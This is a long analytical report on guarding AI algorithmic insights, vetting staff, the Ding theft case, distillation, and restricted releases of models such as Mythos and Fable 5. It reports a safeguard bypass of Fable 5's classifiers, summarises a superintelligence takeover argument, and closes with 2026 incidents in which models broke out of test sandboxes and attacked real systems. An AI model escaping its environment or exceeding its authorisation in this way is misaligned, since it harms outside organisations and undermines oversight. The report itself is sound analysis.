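RAND followed its study of weights with a study of this know-how in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define an algorithmic insight as any new technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. An insight can concern a model's design, data or main training, or later work such as teaching the model to follow instructions or running it more cheaply. The definition excludes weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

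### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

Unlike model weights, some insights can be explained in a few sentences, and some important ones can be conveyed in a half-hour phone call. Others run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes them harder to steal.

How hard an insight is to protect depends on how many people need it as well as on its size. A small team can keep a research idea to itself, but many ideas are useless until engineers across the company build them into the system. A training recipe may also exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, so a thief who can't reach the code can try to get a developer to reveal it.

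Some insights are visible in the product. Anyone who used the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could see what was new about them. A subtle change to the training process, however, may leave no outward sign.

How much a thief would want an insight depends mainly on whether it works on many kinds of model and how long it will stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most important secrets will be bulky ones that are easy to defend.

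They take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and the answer isn't obvious. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the method before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they later trained. But the method also helps make models behave as their developers intend, so a company that had kept it secret would have denied its competitors a safety measure.

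### Five levels of protection

The study adapts RAND's five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, to know-how. Each insight security level (ISL) should stop the same class of attacker as the matching SL. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how.

Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half in person and half in their own time. They rated how feasible each attack method would be for each class of attacker, and how well defences would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to see where a level was too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts in more depth.

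The resulting list has 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of which come from the study of weights. Most of the six new ones work because people can see, hear and remember ideas. A spy might read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw an employee into conversation at a conference, or approach a former employee. The experts worried more about people than about computers, and thought that even an amateur could exploit a former employee or a carelessly stored password.

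To illustrate the levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher called Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team in the company has a secret recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | Some of the measures added | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important devices, detection of intruders | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
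| ISL2 | Sharing by need to know, exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, software that watches for unusual transfers | She gets a summary with the techniques removed, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two teams |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, limits on travel and remote work | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her if it leaks |
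| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, staff with clearances, one top compartment per person | She sends a request through an administrator, without knowing who works on the recipe, and receives the summary on a drive |

The recipe is harder to steal at ISL5 than at ISL1, because a spy would have to get into each compartment separately, whereas at ISL1 a thief who gets one employee's password can read it. But at ISL5, answering a question that Dr Chen could once have settled with a message requires an administrator, two researchers, a security officer and the people who supervise the handover.

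At ISL4 she would also leave her phone outside the secure area and might have her bag searched on the way out. She could not use an AI coding assistant that runs on another company's computers. She would need permission for some foreign trips and would have to report relationships that might expose her to pressure. She would have to take holidays, partly so that whoever covered for her might notice if she had been misusing her access. Some documents might contain small deliberate errors, different in each copy, to help trace a leak, though these could mislead an honest researcher as well as a thief.

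At ISL5, an employee could work on and discuss the insights only in approved buildings. The company might require her to live on site or next door. To move to another top compartment, she would need a formal review and might have to wait through a cooling-off period.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that keeping each person in one compartment is particularly difficult in AI research, because researchers often combine ideas from several areas. Oppenheimer made much the same argument for letting scientists talk freely at Los Alamos. Need-to-know rules also work only if someone can tell who needs what information. Dr Chen knew that the recipe existed and what to ask about it, but a researcher who had never heard of it could not ask, even if it would have solved their problem.

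Internal AI tools make compartments harder to maintain. An assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another. A company with strict compartments would probably have to give each one its own assistant, and would then lose some of the benefit of a tool that can connect work from different teams.

The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which consist largely of ordinary good practice, but disagreed about the physical measures at the higher levels. Some people from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against a hostile state. The experts also disagreed about measures that would slow research. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was necessary and expensive, so the dispute was over whether a particular company's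 secrets justified the expense.

Only one participant listed AI research as an area of expertise, and one listed AI safety. The workshop is therefore better evidence about how spies might steal an insight than about how much research a company could still do under ISL5.

### Vetting a worldwide workforce

AI companies have started to watch their staff and visitors more closely. Constantin describes turnstiles and tented-off areas at OpenAI, and "internal risk" jobs at Anthropic for people from the intelligence agencies. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building. Anthropic has told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. Ordinary background checks are good at catching such applicants but less good at catching someone like Klaus Fuchs, whose identity was genuine and whose clearance was in order.

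Requiring clearances would have a much greater drawback. At ISL5, only people cleared by a single country could see the most sensitive insights, which would normally exclude foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised Americans, who can obtain clearances, so the rule would not exclude all of them. But China alone is a large source of talent. In a count of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent had taken their first degree there.

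A short-lived US licensing requirement showed what a nationality rule might do. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for all users and cut off its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that a general rule like this could make it unprofitable, or even illegal, to develop the most advanced models, because so many foreigners work on them. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, but it could issue a similar order for other models.

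A week before that order, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, had taken a milder approach. It told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The agencies could offer companies help with vetting staff, among other things, but the memorandum does not require AI researchers to hold clearances. The NSA has reportedly considered clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, a much narrower field.

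Just Security proposes matching background checks to the harm each employee could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test whether they can help with weapons would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts abroad. The few who could copy weights or switch off a model's safeguards would undergo vetting close to the government's own. Firms that handle defence technology have managed foreign staff in a similar way for decades.

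The proposal faces some legal obstacles. Most leading AI companies are headquartered in California, where a job applicant can request a copy of certain background reports that an employer buys from an outside investigator. A company may not want to show a suspected spy what the investigator found. Government vetting would avoid this problem, because officials could keep the details confidential and send the company only a recommendation.

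Graded vetting seems better than a ban on foreigners. A ban would exclude many loyal people and encourage some of them to work for competitors abroad, taking what they know with them. But even vetted staff keep what they have learned when they change jobs, and California generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

### The files that Linwei Ding took

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. From about May 2022 to April 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Much of what he uploaded was about computing power more than model design, so it is a borderline case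 under RAND's definition of an insight.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him of all fourteen on 29 January 2026. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying that the evidence merely suggested Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese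 government".

The theft convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding was already appealing when the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

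The case shows that an employee could take a large amount of know-how from a leading company, but it is unclear whether the theft helped anyone. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anybody. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

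A background check when Google hired Ding would probably not have stopped him, because the outside business that prosecutors described began in 2022, three years after he joined. Google detected the copying and reported it, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but he was still working there about 19 months after the uploads began. ISL3 includes software that blocks or flags transfers to personal accounts and looks for unusual behaviour by staff. These measures would have had a better chance than a background check, because they respond to what an employee does after joining.

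### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

A Chinese competitor had a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's within months, though nobody has shown that any files left OpenAI.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also said o1 did better when it had longer to think. But OpenAI didn't publish the details of its training method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

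In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

Much of what DeepSeek needed was already public. By 2022, researchers had published methods for reinforcement learning, for getting models to reason in steps and for training a second model to check solutions. They hadn't shown how much a company could gain by combining such ideas on a large scale. OpenAI showed this when it released o1. Competitors learned from the announcement which of many possible approaches was worth their time and chips, much as physicists had learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

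DeepSeek may also have done some copying. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, which means training on their answers. DeepSeek later denied having done this deliberately for R1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit the company's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models", but this could refer to DeepSeek's use of its own reasoning models to train others. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, which limited what a copier could learn from its answers. Other groups soon used DeepSeek's published method to produce similar behaviour in small models, which suggests that DeepSeek's success came mostly from the method itself.

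DeepSeek most likely rediscovered the technique from published research after learning from o1 which approach to pursue, perhaps with some help from copied answers. The four months count only from when OpenAI revealed its result. OpenAI must have had the technique for some time before then, so its full lead was longer.

According to the lead-time formula, extra security could have added little to the company's lead after the release. Suppose outsiders take four months on average to rediscover a technique they have seen working, a rate of 3 a year. Suppose also that 500 people at the company know the technique and that each leaks it at the earlier illustrative rate of 0.001 a year. The expected lead is then 3.4 months. Stopping every leak would raise it to 4 months, a gain of less than three weeks.

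OpenAI could have kept its lead longer by not releasing o1, but then it could not have sold the model. A company that wants customers for a new ability usually has to show that the ability exists. Techniques used only in its own research are easier to hide, but even those stay secret only until someone rediscovers and publishes them, as DeepSeek did.

### What a stolen idea is worth without chips

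DeepSeek could act quickly because it already had chips, engineers and a strong model to start from. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model it turned into R1, but that figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A thief with the recipe but no data centre could have done little except sell it to someone better equipped.

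Someone who steals an AI insight still needs enough computing power to use it, somewhat as someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. But a bomb always requires some minimum amount of plutonium, while the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has been halving about every eight months.

Suppose a leading company trains its best model on 100,000 chips, and a rival has 10,000 of the same kind. The rival can train an equally good model in the same time once better techniques have cut the number of chips needed to a tenth. The table shows how long that takes if the rival gets each new technique immediately, through theft or publication, and if it gets each one a year late.

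| Rival's chips | Gets techniques at once | Gets techniques a year late |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10,000 | 27 months | 39 months |
| Double every year | 16 months | 23 months |

In this example, perfect secrecy about techniques adds 7 to 12 months to the rival's delay, while the shortage of chips accounts for 16 to 27 months. These figures depend on the assumption that every technique helps a small training run as much as a large one. If some techniques work well only at large scale, the rival would need longer.

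Chinese companies seem to have caught up faster than the table suggests. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 2026) described a Chinese open-source model, Kimi, as "just about as good" as American ones. We can't tell from this comparison alone whether Kimi's developer had more chips than outsiders assumed, found better techniques of its own or learned from other models' answers.

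More efficient techniques also help the leader. A leader with ten times as many chips as its rivals can use the same techniques to train a better model, so a large advantage in computing power can preserve a lead even when ideas spread freely. This matters if the worry is a race between powerful states.

It is much less reassuring if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a deadly germ. At the rate in the example, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. Many more organisations could then afford to train one, however far ahead the leader had moved.

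Some insights can be used with hardly any chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for improving a finished model, such as further training on a small set of examples or connecting it to other software. A small team could apply these to a model that anyone can download, without paying for the main training. A shortage of chips would do little to stop such a team, so keeping the technique secret matters more. But many of these techniques are simple enough to pass on in a conversation, and even ISL5 would be unlikely to contain them for long.

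## Restricting who may use a powerful AI model

A company can announce a model and describe what it does, but let only chosen customers use it. Competitors then know that such a model is possible, but they have to build their own.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text in fluent English. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a paper about the model but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

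By then outsiders had already copied it. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had not released its training data, but its paper explained the design well enough for them to follow.

OpenAI's lead with GPT-2 lasted six months. The company used the time to study misuse with outside researchers, and in November it reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was probably too weak to help propagandists or fraudsters much, so delaying the model's release may not have prevented much harm.

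### Mythos Preview

Anthropic had better reasons for caution when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

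Attackers could have used the model to find such flaws too, and Anthropic did not think its safeguards were good enough to stop them. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. The software developer Simon Willison supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

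On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many of the new organisations work in power, water and health care. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

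### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Mythos 5 went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5, which anyone could use, was the same model with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not get dangerous help.

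Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use either model, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone. The department gave no reason in its letter, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that officials believed Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

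Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It then gave the same task to other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners could still get from other models all the help that Amazon had shown Fable 5 could give, despite the order.

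Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although the government could easily have repeated the test. The government also had a more general reason to worry, because Anthropic accepts that somebody will probably one day find a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. A minor bypass three days after launch was some evidence that people were looking for one, but weak evidence that they were close to finding it.

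### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when something might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

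Both powers also apply only to exports, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as one. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way was not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts the government would succeed with a reply it might make, that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). Export rules already treat a compiled program differently from its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the compiled program. By the same reasoning, every answer a model gives would not be an export just because someone could laboriously copy the model's abilities from its answers.

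A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In July the head of the department's export-control bureau told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

By then the government had backed down. On 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign staff and more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first because it had few enough users for officials to approve them by name. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

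Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to let government officials test future models before release if those models significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

### Approval customer by customer

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to restrict a model before its launch, the first known request of this kind to an American AI company. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day to only about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

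The request was formally voluntary and came while officials were drawing up a system for testing new models under an executive order of 2 June. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release, but that such approval should not become the normal practice. It complained that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems.

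OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, after what Altman called "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The preview had lasted less than two weeks.

OpenAI also reported that the strongest version, Sol, did about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can write working attacks on software. So at least one competitor had roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test within 80 days of Mythos Preview's announcement.

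In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work. The system resembles the one that Wittmann and colleagues used for their withheld data on dangerous proteins, but Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model. The company can cut off any customer who misuses it.

### How distillation copies abilities

Suppose a company wants to use distillation to make its own model better at repairing faulty programs. It collects 100,000 faulty programs, asks a stronger model to repair each one and explain how, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model to give similar answers to the same requests. If this works, the weaker model learns methods it can also apply to other programs.

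Anyone copying a model from its answers still needs chips and engineers, as DeepSeek did, but the answers are cheap. OpenAI charges $30 for a million tokens of Sol's output, so ten billion tokens would cost $300,000. By comparison, the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million.

AI companies also distil their own large models to make smaller ones that are cheaper to run. American companies object when competitors distil their models without permission. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying in this way, and that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had since made a similar accusation. Kratsios added that copying can strip out a model's guardrails.

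On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, it alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

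The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop their models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The token counts alone do not establish this, because they measure how much the companies collected, not how much it helped. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do.

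DeepSeek denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models for R1, saying that ordinary web pages in its training data contained text those models had written. That might explain some resemblance between the models, but not millions of direct exchanges.

Restricting a model to a few hundred approved users makes distillation much harder. Anthropic gave up most of that protection when it offered Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5's classifiers should prevent people from collecting many answers about cyberattacks, but they allow ordinary programming work. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws to its general ability at programming and reasoning, so a competitor might gain some of that skill by training a model on Fable 5's harmless answers.

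### How far behind are open-weight models?

A company's restrictions lose much of their value once somebody else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Anyone can then run that model privately and remove its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested models on simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart. In one of the simulations, a model had to complete 32 steps to break into a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

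The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison of general ability, using an index that combines many tests.

| Test | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
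| Epoch AI's general index, since January 2026 | Best available | Best available | 4 months on average |

The gap in cyber ability had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. At their makers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

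If Mythos Preview followed the same pattern, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. But Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would repeat it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a joint British and American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published on 23 July. The model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model, but was still well behind the best closed models.

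The basic ability to find software flaws with AI had spread before Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence from real software instead of artificial tests and found that AI systems could discover, confirm and repair flaws without human help by October 2025. Within months, open-weight models could also discover and confirm flaws on their own. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore delayed access to a better tool of a kind that people already had.

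Safeguards on the open-weight models did little to make up for this. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be misused, and the model refused none, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The time gained by restricting a model can differ from the gap between two release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes that gap from the time a particular person needs to find a substitute, and from the time before anyone carries out an attack or puts a defence in place. A spy agency with its own expert hackers may lose little when a company denies it access. A criminal without much skill may have to wait for an open-weight model and then learn to use it. Meanwhile, a small software firm outside the programme must defend itself with weaker tools.

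### What defenders did with the time

A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These results are good evidence that early access helped large organisations that have their own security staff.

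Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain in their spare time. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, about one in eight. Its models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws, but outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them. Anthropic had reported 3,225 of the 5,087 without that check, so some may not be real. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

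Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Anthropic replies that publishing details of a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. But because Anthropic also decided who could use the model, few outsiders could check its claims.

After nearly five months, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared how Claude and the software's maintainers had rated the severity of the same flaws. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but his figures come from Anthropic's records.

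Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is safe only if others are unlikely to find it first. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 per cent of secretly held flaws each year. Ignoring leaks, the lead-time formula implies that such a flaw would stay secret for about 17 years on average. If people with good AI models could find half of these flaws within a year, the average would fall to 17 months.

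Even a prompt fix takes a long time to reach everyone. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that large organisations can take more than six months to install a fix on 90 per cent of their machines. Together, these delays can exceed six and a half months, close to the top of AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. Even a flaw found on the first day might barely be fixed everywhere in time, and most were found later.

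The predicted wave of attacks had not clearly shown up in public records by November. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but that the time between disclosure and attack had not noticeably changed. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported a fall to ten hours, but it measured how soon somebody could confirm a working attack. The restrictions may have helped to hold attackers back, or Anthropic may have overestimated the danger, but the records can't show which.

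The restrictions also took tools away from defenders. The June order interrupted security teams in allied countries that had been using Mythos 5, and it shut out every Fable 5 customer for nearly three weeks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to identify which of their foreign employees could access the models, even indirectly through other software. Less powerful models had also helped defenders. In three weeks that spring, business customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

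Anthropic's limited release in April was easier to justify than the order in June. In April there were no adequate safeguards, and the people who got the model used it to repair software that billions of others depend on. The June order interrupted the same kind of work because of a bypass that, according to Anthropic's tests, gave attackers nothing new. OpenAI's short preview burdened users less than the order did, but it also gave defenders less time to prepare. In both cases, the greatest need was for more people to check and install repairs, so paying more open-source maintainers might have done as much good as keeping the model from attackers for another month.

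## AI systems that do harm without being stolen

Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to some of their models in 2026 because they feared what attackers would do with them. In the same year, models from both companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests, though no one had stolen the models. These were small examples of misalignment, which protecting models from theft does little to prevent.

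### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case that it does not matter who builds the most powerful AI. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, will kill everyone if anybody builds it with methods like today's.

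Engineers do not write an AI model's goals, and they cannot read those goals in its trained weights. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think a model trained this way will have goals that match the intended ones only under the conditions of training. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had many surviving children, but produced people who like sweet tastes and sex and now use artificial sweeteners and contraception.

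An AI system could achieve almost any goal more easily with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch it off or build a rival to it. A superintelligence would therefore have a reason to get rid of people even if it had nothing against them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to succeed, even though nobody can predict how, just as we can expect a strong chess program to beat a beginner without predicting its moves. Its developers would then have no chance to learn from their mistake.

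If all this is right, a laboratory that no spy could enter would be as deadly as one that leaked everything, much as a bomb that ignited the atmosphere would have killed people whichever country set it off. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, with inspectors monitoring large collections of AI chips. They would also forbid people to publish more efficient training techniques, because a limit on chips would fail if new techniques let people do more with fewer chips. Their proposal is closer to Joy's relinquishment than to secrecy, since nobody would be allowed to continue the research in private.

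Critics mainly object to two of the premises. The philosopher William MacAskill, among others, has argued that a system with somewhat wrong goals would not necessarily try to take over the world, and that developers have much more control over AI than evolution had over humans. They can test a model, look inside it, retrain it and use other models to monitor it. Critics also doubt that AI will suddenly leap from harmless to unstoppable. If it improves in steps, developers can learn from the failures of each generation before they build the next. Much of the disagreement is about whether those lessons will still apply to a system strong enough to escape control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that weaker systems are a poor guide to how such a system would behave.

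The value of secrecy depends on how likely each developer of a superintelligence is to cause a disaster. Suppose each has an independent 5 per cent chance. Ten developers would then create a total risk of about 40 per cent, so keeping weights and methods away from nine of them would prevent most of the danger. If the chance is 95 per cent, as Yudkowsky and Soares might put it, disaster is likely even with one developer. Developers who use similar methods may also share blind spots, in which case each additional developer adds less risk than if the chances were independent.

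### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

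Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and encouraged other companies to check their own tests. In early August, Meta disclosed a similar break-in (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. In an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took actions they had not authorised (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

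Anthropic later found a fourth incident among its own tests and published a longer analysis of the first three. In each test, the model's instructions described a fictional target and an environment with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it obtained from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack when it realised the target was real.

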